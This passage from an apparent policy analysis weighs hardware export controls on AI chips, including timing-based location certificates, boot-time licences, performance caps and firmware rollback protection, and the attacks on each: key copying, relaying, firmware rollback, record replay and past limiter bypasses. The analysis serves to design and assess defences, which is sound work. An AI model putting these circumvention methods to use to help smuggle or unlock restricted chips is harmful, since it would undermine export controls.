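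The measured time also includes the chip's own work, so each millisecond it spends computing a signature adds 150 km to the distance the landmark has to allow for. The landmark cannot safely subtract a typical signing time, because an owner who found a way to speed up the signing could use the time saved to make the chip seem closer than it is. It would be better to do the slow work before the timer starts, by having the chip and the landmark agree on a temporary secret in an exchange that the chip signs with its device key. The timed reply would then need only a short calculation on the nonce and that secret. The secret would have to stay inside the protected part of the chip, because anyone with a copy could answer from a server in Singapore.

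### A location certificate as a licence

The landmark's measurement does not restrict the chip by itself. For a boot check, the result must return to the chip in a form that the firmware can verify.

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a company, Lucid Computing, that is working on "sovereignty certificates", signed records of where a device was at a given moment. Joining such a certificate to the nonce-based licence in Petrie's 2025 paper would give roughly this sequence:

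1. The chip starts with an allowance of zero. Its firmware generates a nonce and sends it out through the host, but refuses all jobs.
2. A landmark sends back a nonce of its own and times the chip's reply. The chip signs both nonces.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of device keys, and compares the reply time with the cut-off for that area. If the reply is too slow, it tries again.
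4. If the chip passes, the landmark signs a certificate that contains the device ID, the chip's nonce and a number of clock cycles.
5. The firmware verifies the signature, the device ID and the nonce. If all three are right, it adds the cycles to its allowance and accepts work.
6. Before the allowance runs out, the firmware generates a new nonce and the process repeats.

Step 5 is an ordinary licence check, so a chip that can already test licences would need little new code for it. The landmark operators keep the cut-offs, so the firmware doesn't need a map or a list of permitted countries. If a government added a country to its restricted list, it could have the cut-offs changed without a firmware update.

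The chip has to exchange messages before it is authorised to work, so its management firmware would probably have to be running already, in a restricted state that allowed only the location test.

The keys used to sign the certificates are another weak point. If each of 500 landmarks held its own key, thieves could steal one from the worst-guarded landmark, perhaps a machine in rented space abroad. Landmarks could instead send their measurements to a central office, which would sign the certificates on better-protected equipment. A thief who took over one landmark could still send the office false measurements, so the office might require two landmarks to agree before it signed.

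### Expiry, shipping and outages

A certificate records where the chip was when the landmark timed it. The certificate has to expire because the chip could be smuggled elsewhere soon afterwards. An expiry date would not work on a chip without a trustworthy clock, but the certificate could instead expire after a set number of clock cycles. At 1.7 GHz, a day of operation is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ cycles.

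Most moves would end the permission before the certificate expires. People normally unplug a server before shipping it, and the allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. When the chip restarts in Shenzhen, it generates a new nonce, which the certificate from Singapore does not match. The expiry limit matters if a smuggler keeps the server running on batteries during the journey. That would be awkward for one server and very expensive for 300, but with a month-long certificate it might be worth trying for a few valuable machines. With a one-day certificate, the chip would stop working soon after it arrived.

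Unlike ordinary licences, location certificates cannot be stockpiled, which is useful against smugglers but hard on honest data centres with poor connections. Petrie suggested satellite links or couriers as a backup for nonce-based licences, but a courier is too slow for a timing test. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, is also too slow, because the signal must travel up to it and back down in each direction, which takes nearly half a second. A satellite in low orbit, at around 550 km, adds as little as 7 ms and might keep a chip under the cut-off if a landmark were close to the ground station.

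An outage would also be more serious with a boot check than with a reporting system. Anyone who controls part of the network between the chip and the landmark can slow the messages. In a reporting system this produces a false alarm, which an official can investigate while the chips keep working. With a boot check, the chips would stop once their certificates ran out. A hostile government or criminal gang that could delay a data centre's traffic for long enough could shut down its accelerators without breaking into them. Longer-lasting certificates would give the owner more time to find another route, but they would also give a smuggler more time.

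El Español notes that a chip cannot report its location while it is off, in storage or disconnected from the internet. Officials therefore could not tell a crate of chips in a Penang warehouse from one on its way to Shenzhen. This would matter less with a boot check, because the chips in either crate could not do any work until they had passed the test. But some lawful owners, such as banks and defence contractors, keep their machines off the internet permanently. They would need an exemption, perhaps with regular inspections in place of the timing test.

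### Near borders

The Singapore example is easy because China is far away. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Friendship Pass, a crossing into China, and light makes that round trip in about 0.9 ms. To confirm that a chip in Hanoi is outside China, a landmark in the city would need a reply within that time, including any delay from the network, the host and the chip. This may be possible if the chip replies very quickly, but a landmark in Bangkok would be too far away.

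The method stops working at shorter distances. According to El Español, an analysis by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found that even in the best conditions such a system could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 km. Light takes 0.13 ms to travel 20 km and back, and a busy switch or a slow host can easily add that much delay. The test could therefore show that a chip was around Singapore, but enforcing a rule that allowed chips in Singapore and forbade them in Johor, across a narrow strait, would require other evidence.

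This matters less under the present US rules, because the main question is whether a chip is in China, and most large data centres outside China are hundreds of kilometres from its border. The hard cases are in places near the border, such as northern Vietnam, where a regulator could require inspections or refuse to rely on timing.

El Español adds that officials cannot tell from a processor's location whether the authorised company or another customer is using it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats the place, the user and the purpose as three separate things to verify.

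### If someone copies the device key

The timing test measures the distance to whatever holds the device key. As long as the key exists only inside the chip, this is the distance to the chip. A smuggler could put an ordinary server in Singapore to receive the landmark's messages, but the server could not sign them. It would have to forward each nonce to the chip in Guangzhou and wait for the answer, and the delay would expose the smuggler.

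If the smuggler extracts the key, he can put a copy on the server in Singapore. The server then signs the nonce in under a millisecond, the landmark issues a certificate, and the server forwards it to the chip in Guangzhou, which accepts it because the device ID and the nonce are right. A single cheap server could do this for thousands of chips. The test would not detect the deception, because the landmark would be accurately measuring the distance to the server instead of the chip.

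How much this would help a smuggler depends on whether he can copy keys in bulk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for mandatory location checks, concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It still considers them a strong deterrent to large data-centre projects, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That argument is good if each key takes a week in a laboratory to extract. But if one software flaw exposed the keys of every chip of a given model, a smuggler could fake the locations of thousands of chips with little more effort than faking one.

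In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel point out that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its stored key. They propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead, based on tiny physical differences between chips of the same model. Their prototype recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. El Español describes similar experimental work on Nvidia's H200. Small, early tests cannot show how often two chips among a million would look alike, or whether a smuggler could record a chip's fingerprint and have another machine imitate it. A fingerprint that took seconds to measure would also be too slow for the timed reply, so the designer would have to link it to something faster.

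### Prototypes and the CSET study

Developers have demonstrated timing tests on real accelerators. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, with landmarks running on Google Cloud Run, which rents out computing on Google's servers. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also cites an H100 demonstration. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia built its own version and showed it privately before release. The optional software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays to servers run by Nvidia. It was to come first to Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

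The H100 result matters because that chip is already in data centres around the world. It can prove its identity to a distant server, which can time the reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that a software update could add location checks to the attestation features that modern GPUs already have. However, none of these accounts describes an accelerator being blocked from starting after failing the test, or a skilled attacker trying to cheat. A location report can come from host software that the owner could remove, while a boot check would need changes to firmware that only Nvidia can sign.

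In the CSET study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of enforcing export controls on AI chips. They concluded that timing tests and physical inspections were the two best methods, and that timing tests were more cost-effective. They recommended a timing system with a small number of inspections.

The two methods seem to complement each other. A timing test can cover 100,000 chips every day, but it cannot find a chip that is switched off or detect a copied key. An inspector can find switched-off chips by counting racks, and has a chance of detecting copied keys. If 2,400 chips at a site in Johor have just passed the timing test and an inspector finds only one server there, someone has probably copied the keys. Inspectors can visit only a few sites, and the timing results would help them choose which.

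CSET's comparison concerns verification, which gives officials information. It supports using timing as evidence, but it does not show that a chip should stop itself when that evidence is missing. Inspectors can correct a false alarm before anyone loses work, whereas a boot check would act on it as soon as the current certificate ran out.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does

Fleet Intelligence, the tracking tool that Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use, is mainly a product for managing data centres. According to Nvidia, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects readings such as power use, temperature, memory errors and how busy each GPU is, and sends them to a cloud service, where the customer sees them on a dashboard. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code.

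The service also runs an integrity check, daily or on demand, in which an Nvidia server compares the GPU's attestation with the expected values. A fake chip should fail this check. The service offers the check only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. This excludes Hopper chips such as the H100, although others have demonstrated a timing test on the H100.

How the tool establishes location is less clear. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says that customers sort their machines into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries. A newly enrolled machine has no zone until the customer assigns one. The guide describes nothing that would stop a customer from assigning a rack in Shenzhen to a zone named Johor, and neither it nor Nvidia's product announcement describes a test based on communication delays. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking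 of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* nevertheless says that the system gathers the locations of individual accelerators, and mentions Nvidia's earlier work on estimating them from network delays. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify location for government audits.

If the audits use signed and timed replies, a smuggler would have to steal device keys to deceive them, but if they rely on zones that the customer filled in, the smuggler only has to lie on a form, as the shell company in Malaysia did. Even then, the signed identity would help an inspector match the chips in a rack with the ones on the dashboard.

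Nvidia extended the requirement in two steps. In early November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to be official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. By default the tool did not require customers to share their location with Nvidia or the US government, as Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg. The announcement of 30 November covered "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia had not said when the rule would take effect, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused.

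The stated coverage of more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs is close to the number that O'Gara and colleagues give as an example of what a single leading developer uses to train its models. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that "tens of millions of GPUs" are in service in approved countries (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). If the total were 20 million, 100,000 would be 0.5% of it. The share of export-controlled accelerators could be much higher, because Nvidia's total may include gaming cards and other chips that the rules barely affect.

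Fleet Intelligence's agent only reads data, and Nvidia says the software cannot modify a GPU's configuration or operation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia could not switch off chips even if it learned from the software that they had reached China. A smuggler could also choose not to install the agent, and the documented start-up sequence for Nvidia's chips does not depend on it.

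Nvidia's leverage is therefore commercial. It can revoke a cloud company's partner status or stop selling to it, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. The threat should deter a company that expects to buy the next generation of chips, but it would do little to deter a shell company that planned to place one order and disappear.

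## Refusing to start, disabling features or capping performance

A chip that finds no valid licence or location certificate may stop computing, as in Petrie's design. O'Gara and colleagues also consider milder responses, in which the chip loses one capability, such as fast memory transfers, or keeps all its capabilities at reduced performance. The response determines how much a smuggled chip is still worth to its new owner, and what an honest owner loses if the check wrongly rejects their chip.

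### Refusing to start

The simplest way to stop an accelerator from starting is to withhold a program it needs. On a Hopper chip, that program would be the management firmware. Without it, the arithmetic units have power but receive no work.

The units would still work, so an attacker who found another way to send them jobs would not need the missing firmware. A designer can prevent this with the reset signal, which holds a circuit in its starting state while the signal is on. A circuit in reset executes no instructions, whoever sends them. Cutting off the units' clock signal or power has the same effect. Petrie does not say which of these methods his design would use. He warns that attackers might disable the halting mechanism, and that the defence depends on how the manufacturer builds the mechanism.

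If a licence expires while the chip is working, the management firmware is already running, so it is too late to withhold it. The firmware can reject new jobs and let the current one finish, or it can put the compute units into reset immediately and lose their unfinished work.

The owner of a blocked chip can't do useful computing with it, but should still be able to read its device ID, collect an attestation and load a licence, as long as the designer keeps those functions outside the blocked part. The block is easy to reverse because it doesn't alter the chip, which will start normally once it has a valid licence. A designer could instead make the block permanent by burning a fuse, but then a chip blocked through a clerical error could not be restored.

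If a chip wrongly refuses to start, its owner loses all of its output. Burga values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, 10,000 H100s cost about $137,000 a day when the purchase is spread over five years, not counting electricity, buildings or lost customers.

Even a very low error rate can disrupt a large training run, because the chips work in step and one missing chip can hold up the others until a spare replaces it. If each licence renewal wrongly fails for one chip in 100,000, a run on 10,000 chips has about a 10% chance of losing at least one chip at each renewal. With daily renewals, that means an interruption roughly every ten days. Operators of large clusters already replace failed chips regularly, so they could handle these refusals the same way. A mistake at the licensing office would be much worse, because it could stop all 10,000 chips at once, and operators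 don't keep enough spares to replace them all.

### Switching off features

Manufacturers already sell chips with parts switched off. The full H100 design has 144 blocks of arithmetic units, and the version in most large AI servers uses 132 of them, which lets Nvidia sell chips that have a few defective blocks. Those blocks are disabled permanently, but a boot check needs a restriction it can reverse, so the firmware would write a setting into a control register, a small memory inside the chip, and lock it until the next reset. Having the hardware leave the licensed features off until the firmware enables them is safer, because an attacker who crashes the firmware partway through then gets the restricted chip.

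The owner's loss depends on which parts stay off. The firmware could, for example, disable the matrix units, which do most AI arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second with these units, but only about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second without them, or 7% as many. The owner could still train a model, but very slowly. Scientific programs that never use the matrix units would run as before.

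Switching off memory would mainly affect large models. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Two H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold it. If the firmware left only 16 gigabytes on each chip, the owner would need nine chips. A model that fits in 16 gigabytes would still run at full speed.

The links between chips may be the most useful target, because training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Hopper's stored settings already control NVLink. O'Gara and colleagues describe a finer control, in which each chip encrypts everything it sends to other chips and a regulator limits how many chips receive the decryption keys. The H100 has dedicated encryption circuits for its connection to the host, but NVLink would probably need its own.

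They also describe ways round a limit on links between chips. Chips can pass data through the host processors instead, though more slowly, and a designer could discourage this by adding delay to that connection. The owner could also split a training run among several permitted groups of chips. Each group would work out its own corrections to the model, and a few tampered chips would carry the averages from one group to the next. An attacker would have to break only those few chips, but would have to break every chip if each one needed a licence. Training methods that need less communication would make the limit even less effective, without any tampering.

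A licence and a restart would restore any of these features. An owner who does not use the restricted feature might not notice a wrongful restriction, but it can stop a job if, for example, the model no longer fits in memory.

### Capping performance

A chip's speed depends on its clock, and today's accelerators already slow their clocks when they get too hot. Firmware could use the same controls to cap the clock speed. Reducing a 1.7 GHz clock to 170 MHz would cut arithmetic throughput to 10% of its normal level. The firmware could also leave the clock alone and let the arithmetic units run for only one millisecond in every ten.

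A limit on power is harder to set accurately. The power a circuit uses in switching is roughly proportional to V² × f, where V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. A chip can run at a lower voltage when its clock is slower. If the voltage falls in proportion to the frequency, power is proportional to f³. Halving the power then reduces the chip's speed to 79% (the cube root of one half). Reducing the speed to 10% would require a thousandth of the power, which is less than a large chip draws when idle.

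Limiting memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, slows some jobs far more than others. For example, a language model with 7 billion parameters might take up 14 gigabytes, and the chip has to read nearly all of those parameters to produce each token, or fragment of text. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters once takes 4.2 ms and a single user gets at most 239 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only about 0.014 ms.

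Capping arithmetic at 10% of full speed would raise that 0.014 ms to 0.14 ms. The chip would still spend most of its time waiting for memory, so the single user would notice almost no difference. Capping memory bandwidth at 10% would cut the user's output to 24 tokens a second. A commercial service, however, answers many users with each pass through the model. In this simplified example, one chip could serve about 300 users at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck, and the 10% cap on arithmetic would lower that to about 30. A rule limiting chips to "10% of full performance" therefore has to specify what the chip should limit.

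The owner of a capped chip can still run any program, and a licence can lift the cap without a restart if the firmware keeps checking for one. A mistaken cap is less disruptive than a mistaken refusal to start. A hospital that uses a model to read scans might have to put the urgent ones first, but it would still get results.

### The effect on 10,000 chips

If a job divides perfectly among chips, 10,000 chips capped at 10% of full speed do the work of 1,000 uncapped chips. If an H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, the cap lengthens a run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips from 29 days to 290.

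The smuggler in the Malaysian case would have paid about $60 million for 2,400 H100s at Burga's price. If the chips were capped at 10% of their full performance, he would have the equivalent of 240, worth $6 million. Few companies would pay that much for so little computing power, but a government that badly wanted it might.

A cap on links has a different effect. Suppose each step of a training run takes one second of arithmetic followed by a quarter of a second of exchanging results. The table compares this run with 10,000 separate jobs that each fit on one chip.

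| Penalty on all 10,000 chips | Speed of the training run | Speed of the single-chip jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal to start | 0% | 0% |
| Arithmetic capped at 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Links capped at 10% | 36% | 100% |

With slower links, the exchange takes 2.5 seconds instead of 0.25, so each step takes 3.5 seconds instead of 1.25. Runs that communicate more would slow down further. If the exchange originally took as long as the arithmetic, the same cap would cut the run to 18% of its original speed. A developer could recover some of the loss by overlapping communication with arithmetic.

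Burga also matches penalties to aims. He suggests limits on links to prevent unauthorised training of models with military uses, and offline licensing to control who has a chip and where. A link cap alone would be a weak penalty for smuggling, because the smuggler could still use each chip to run finished models or rent it out for small jobs.

### Why one check at start-up is not enough

A chip that checks its authorisation only at start-up will not check again until the next restart, and the owner decides when that happens. An owner who expected to fail the check would have good reason to put off repairs and firmware updates and to buy a better backup power supply. An honest owner can also be affected, because if his licence arrives an hour late, his chip stays restricted until he interrupts his work to restart it.

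Petrie's allowance avoids this because it runs out during use. It needs no network connection, but the chip receives no new information while the allowance lasts.

A periodic re-check repeats the whole test while the chip is working. It is better suited to checking location, which can change, but it needs a connection each time, and a failed connection can look the same as a failed test.

The manufacturer could also build in a timer that forces a restart after, say, 30 days. Each restart would repeat the licence check and secure boot, which would reload the firmware from a signed copy. This matters if an attacker has altered the running firmware, because altered firmware could ignore an expired allowance or skip a re-check. The timer would have to be a circuit that the firmware could not switch off. Forced restarts are the most disruptive remedy, since they interrupt every owner's work, and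 under Petrie's design each one also discards the unused part of a licence.

Expiry seems the best basis for ordinary enforcement, and a location test can supply the evidence for each renewal. If renewals come every 24 hours, a regulator's decision takes effect within a day, and after half a day on average. Chips at high risk of tampering could also be forced to restart occasionally, during maintenance the owner has already planned.

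### Grace periods and slow modes

Frequent checks create more chances for mistakes to do damage. Under Burga's draft rule, location checks would focus on avoiding false negatives, in which a smuggled chip appears to be in a permitted place. Checks tuned this way will tend to produce more false alarms about honest owners. O'Gara and colleagues list reducing false alarms as an open research question, because these alarms could disrupt work unnecessarily.

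A sudden halt loses whatever the chips have computed since they last saved their progress. If 10,000 chips save once an hour, the average loss is half an hour on each, or 5,000 chip-hours. If each chip costs $25,000 and is used for five years, that is about $2,900 of hardware time. Several days of waiting for a correction would cost far more. A warning before expiry would let the owner save the work in progress, but it would not shorten the wait.

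A grace period lets the chip continue at full speed for a while after its licence expires. If every restart began a new seven-day grace period, an owner could restart weekly and never need another licence. The chip could end the grace period whenever it lost power, but then the owner would have no grace period after a power cut, when they might need it most. A grace period that continues across restarts requires a protected record of how much of it the chip has used.

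A slow mode needs no such record if the reduced speed is available to everyone, because restarting gains the owner nothing. After a storm that cut off both power and network, the chips could restart at 10% speed while the owner tried to reach the regulator. Smugglers would benefit too. With a single seven-day grace period, 2,400 stolen chips would provide 16,800 chip-days of work. At 10% speed for five years, they would provide about 438,000, or 26 times as many. Even at 1% speed, they would provide about 44,000.

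For a policy aimed at smuggling, one short grace period at full speed therefore gives smugglers less computing than an unlimited slow mode. The two also work in sequence, for example a week at full speed, a month at 10% and then a halt. Spare licences held on the chip serve much the same purpose as a grace period, and the regulator can decide how many each owner gets.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

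Nvidia tried a performance cap on ordinary customers in 2021. Gamers could not find graphics cards because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded computers for performing huge numbers of calculations called hashes. On 18 February, Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by around 50%. The card went on sale a week later. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told journalists the limit was "not just a driver thing" but required a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

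Nvidia itself broke the limit within three weeks, when in March it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that contained code for internal use. Notebookcheck reported that the driver raised the card's mining speed from 25 million hashes a second to between 45 and 50 million. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the download, but copies were already circulating and the driver had no expiry date. The limit remained partly effective because the driver did not run on Linux, which large mining operations preferred, and some other checks still worked.

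Nvidia's repair covered only new cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reports that cards shipped from mid-May 2021 required driver 466.27 or later and would not run the faulty driver, 470.05. Driver 466.27 was newer despite its lower number, so a card that accepted any driver numbered 466.27 or higher would also have accepted 470.05. The repair therefore needed another way to determine which driver was newer.

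The improved limit, which Nvidia extended to most of its RTX 30 cards, lasted about a year. In August 2021, NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a way to reach 70% of full speed. By May 2022 it had restored full speed on all but two of the limited models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Ethereum ended mining that September. In October, Nvidia reportedly removed the limit in driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs*, 2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed the change on an RTX 3080 Ti, where mining a related currency sped up from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second.

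The March accident is the part most relevant to a boot check. A signature proves that the manufacturer signed a program, but not that it meant to release it. If a manufacturer mistakenly released firmware without the licence test, every chip able to load it could run unrestricted until rollback protection excluded that version. Owners who wanted to keep their chips unrestricted would decline the update.

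NiceHash's success is weaker evidence because the mining limit had to recognise a type of work and relied partly on a driver that ran on the owner's computer. A licence check in firmware would do neither. But the RTX 3060 had a list price of $329, and an attacker has much more to gain from unlocking chips that cost $25,000 each.

An attacker can get around a limiter by removing its test, faking the condition it tests for, breaking the connection between the test and the limit, or doing the work with parts that the limit doesn't affect. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers still need to find out which of these methods would work on the throttling controls of current chips. One piece of software got around the mining limit on many cards, and Rohlf feared that chip licences would have the same weakness.

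### Intel's licensed processor features

Intel built something much closer to Petrie's licence into its server processors. *Documentation* (Box, 2021), a proposed addition to Linux dated 24 September 2021, described a way to activate extra features after manufacture. The owner first loaded a key into the processor's internal memory, then loaded a licence. The processor used the key to authenticate the licence before changing its own configuration. Intel called this Software Defined Silicon and later On Demand.

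Intel offered licences to activate features on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, either for a one-time payment or for a charge based on use. The features included circuits for moving data, balancing network traffic and speeding up encryption. A newly licensed feature was fully active only after a complete restart.

Intel's technical documents describe most of the parts in Petrie's outline. Each licence carried the number of one processor, and the processor's count of licences could only go up. For metered licences, the processor counted the time in use, by default in seconds. It could also produce an attestation of its licences and meter readings. After too many failed attempts to load a licence, it accepted no more until the owner switched it off and on. It also reported when its licence memory had reached 50%, 75% and 90% of its permitted updates. This limit on updates is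 a milder version of the fuse shortage in Petrie's design.

On Demand shows that a manufacturer can put a signed licence, a meter and a one-way record into a commercial server chip, but it provides little evidence about whether they would withstand a determined attacker. A Xeon without a licence still worked as a processor, so breaking the system would have gained a customer only a few extra features, whereas breaking a boot check would unlock the whole accelerator.

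Intel archived its public software repository for On Demand on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* adds that Intel removed most of the documents from its website, and infers that the company has abandoned the scheme. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. Customers had complained that they were paying twice for circuits already in their processors. Buyers of accelerators might object more strongly to a licence that controlled the whole chip, unless it let them buy chips that export rules would otherwise deny them.

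### Export models with slower links or less arithmetic

Nvidia's export models show how much different performance cuts matter, although their limits are permanent and so provide no evidence about licence checks. In late 2022, after the first US controls, Nvidia introduced the A800 for China. It kept the arithmetic speed of the A100, the leading Ampere chip, but its links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 followed, with links running at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900.

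Those cuts were mild. In the training example above, the A800's slower links would leave a large run at 91% of its original speed, and the H800's at 80%. The United States stopped using link speed as a criterion in October 2023 and brought both chips under its controls. Burga's 2025 chart of export thresholds puts the A100 and A800 at the same point because it plots only processing performance and performance per unit of chip area.

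The H20's cut is much larger and applies to arithmetic speed. A chip's score under the export rules is its operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The H100 scores about 15,800 by Burga's figures, and the H20 scores just under 2,400, or 15% as much. A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100.

But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, at about 4 terabytes a second. For the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier, that raises the maximum speed for a single user from 239 tokens a second to about 286. A chip with 85% less arithmetic capacity can therefore answer one person's questions slightly faster than the original. A boot check that capped only arithmetic would leave smuggled chips just as useful for this purpose.

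## Protecting the firmware, the records and the keys

A penalty is useful only if the owner cannot remove the check that imposes it. The owner of an accelerator controls almost everything around it, including the server, the driver, the network connection and the disk that holds the firmware files. Without opening the chip, he could alter the firmware or load a release from before the check existed. He could reuse an old licence or share one licence among many chips. He could also falsely tell the regulator that he had installed an update.

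### Five attacks and the features that stop them

Secure boot prevents a chip from running altered firmware. If the owner deletes the licence test, the manufacturer's signature no longer matches the file, and the chip will not run it. CNAS cites the iPhone as a familiar example of a device whose chip stops its owner from installing unauthorised software.

Rollback protection stops the owner from going back to a firmware release that lacks the test. The chip stores a version floor, a number that can only rise, and rejects any release numbered below it.

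The record of used licences prevents reuse, as long as the owner cannot rewrite it or restore an earlier version. A device ID that the owner cannot change prevents chips from sharing a licence. On the H100, the ID could be tied to the device key. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, says Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses at production and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

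Attestation deals with false claims about updates. As the chip starts, each program takes the fingerprint of the next one before running it, and adds that fingerprint to a special register. Software cannot overwrite the register. It can only extend it:

R_new = H(R_old, m)

Here R is the value in the register, m is the new fingerprint and H is a hash function. An altered program could add more fingerprints after its own, but it would have to run the hash backwards to remove its own, which nobody knows how to do. The chip then signs the final value with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Anyone who knows the fingerprints of the genuine programs can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the signed value.

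An attestation of the firmware now running does not show whether the chip would still accept an older version. An owner could start the new firmware, collect the attestation, and restart with the old firmware an hour later. Petrie therefore wants the attestation to include the version floor, the oldest version the chip will accept, and hopes manufacturers could add it as another field if it is missing.

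He rates the features a chip needs as follows:

| Feature | What can happen without it | Petrie's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | The owner runs altered firmware, or a release from before the check | High |
| Lasting memory that an attacker cannot easily change | The owner reuses licences, or gives many chips the same ID | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
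| Attestation of the version floor and of licence use | The regulator cannot tell whether a chip still accepts old firmware or whether its owner is hoarding licences | Medium |
| Several usage meters | Tampering with one meter goes unnoticed | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper proofing | Inspectors miss a physical attack | Medium |

The exception in the second row is slightly too broad, because a chip that requests a new licence at every start still needs a protected identity.

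"Medium" also seems low for attestation when customers already have the chips. A factory can raise the version floor on a new chip before shipping it, but once a chip has been sold, attestation is the only evidence short of a visit that the owner has raised the floor.

### Why signing a record does not protect it

Suppose a chip keeps its record of used licences in ordinary flash memory on the circuit board, and signs the record with its device key. The chip has just used licence 7, so the record contains 7. The owner copies the flash memory to a file. He then uses licences 8 and 9, and the chip updates the record to 9.

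He cannot change the 9 back to a 7, because he cannot sign the result, but he can write the saved copy back into the flash memory. The chip signed that copy itself, so the signature is valid and the chip accepts licences 8 and 9 again. He can do this as often as he likes. Encrypting the record would not prevent this, because he does not need to read it.

The signature proves that the chip wrote the record but not that the record is the latest one. To check that, the chip could compare the record with a counter that the owner cannot turn back. If the chip burns a fuse for each licence and writes the fuse count into each record, an old record will no longer match the fuses, and the chip will reject it. Petrie prefers to record licences with the same kind of rising counter that protects the firmware version, partly because the scheme already depends on that counter. The drawback is that the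 chip has a limited number of fuses, which limits how many licences it can record.

### How a version floor works in practice

Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes in detail the rollback protection for its DRIVE chips, which go into cars. The H100 may work differently, but the account shows what a designer has to decide. The chip compares a version number in the signed part of each program with a minimum stored in its fuses. The program may run if its number is equal to or higher than the minimum. Otherwise, the chip halts and begins a recovery procedure.

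For the first main start-up program, the floor is the sum of two values. Nvidia sets the first at the factory in seven fuses, which hold a binary number up to 127. Software cannot change it. The second is the number of fuses burned in a separate set of 32, which software can burn after sale. If the factory value is 5 and software has burned three fuses, the floor is 8, so the chip refuses release 7 and accepts release 8. If software burns one fuse every three months, the 32 fuses last eight years.

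A licence scheme also needs the loader, the program already running, to check the next program's version before starting it. Nvidia calls this a loader-enforced check. In a self-enforced check, the new program tests its own version. This cannot stop a release written before the check existed, because that release does not contain it. On the DRIVE chips, the firmware for the Falcon controllers has only a self-enforced check, and Nvidia lists the loader's check for it as still to be determined. Controllers from the same family also handle start-up on Ampere accelerators.

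The DRIVE software makes other choices that suit a car but would be wrong for a licence. It raises the floor only if the carmaker has opted in and the chip's temperature and supply voltages are suitable for burning fuses. Otherwise the chip starts as usual and tries again next time. An owner who wanted to keep old firmware could keep conditions unsuitable, so an accelerator with a boot check should not work until it has raised the floor.

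Raising the floor above the newest existing release is also dangerous, because the chip will then refuse every available release and nobody can lower the floor. The DRIVE software reduces this risk by never raising the floor above the older of the two firmware copies the chip keeps. On chips with a security setting enabled, it also locks the fuses before the operating system starts, so that malicious software cannot disable the chip this way.

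### What Nvidia documents for the H100 and its successors

The H100 has many of these features. In a product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the chip, NVIDIA (2024) describes a separate device called the CEC. The CEC authenticates the contents of the card's firmware ROM before letting the GPU boot from it, and provides rollback protection, key revocation, secure updates and remote attestation.

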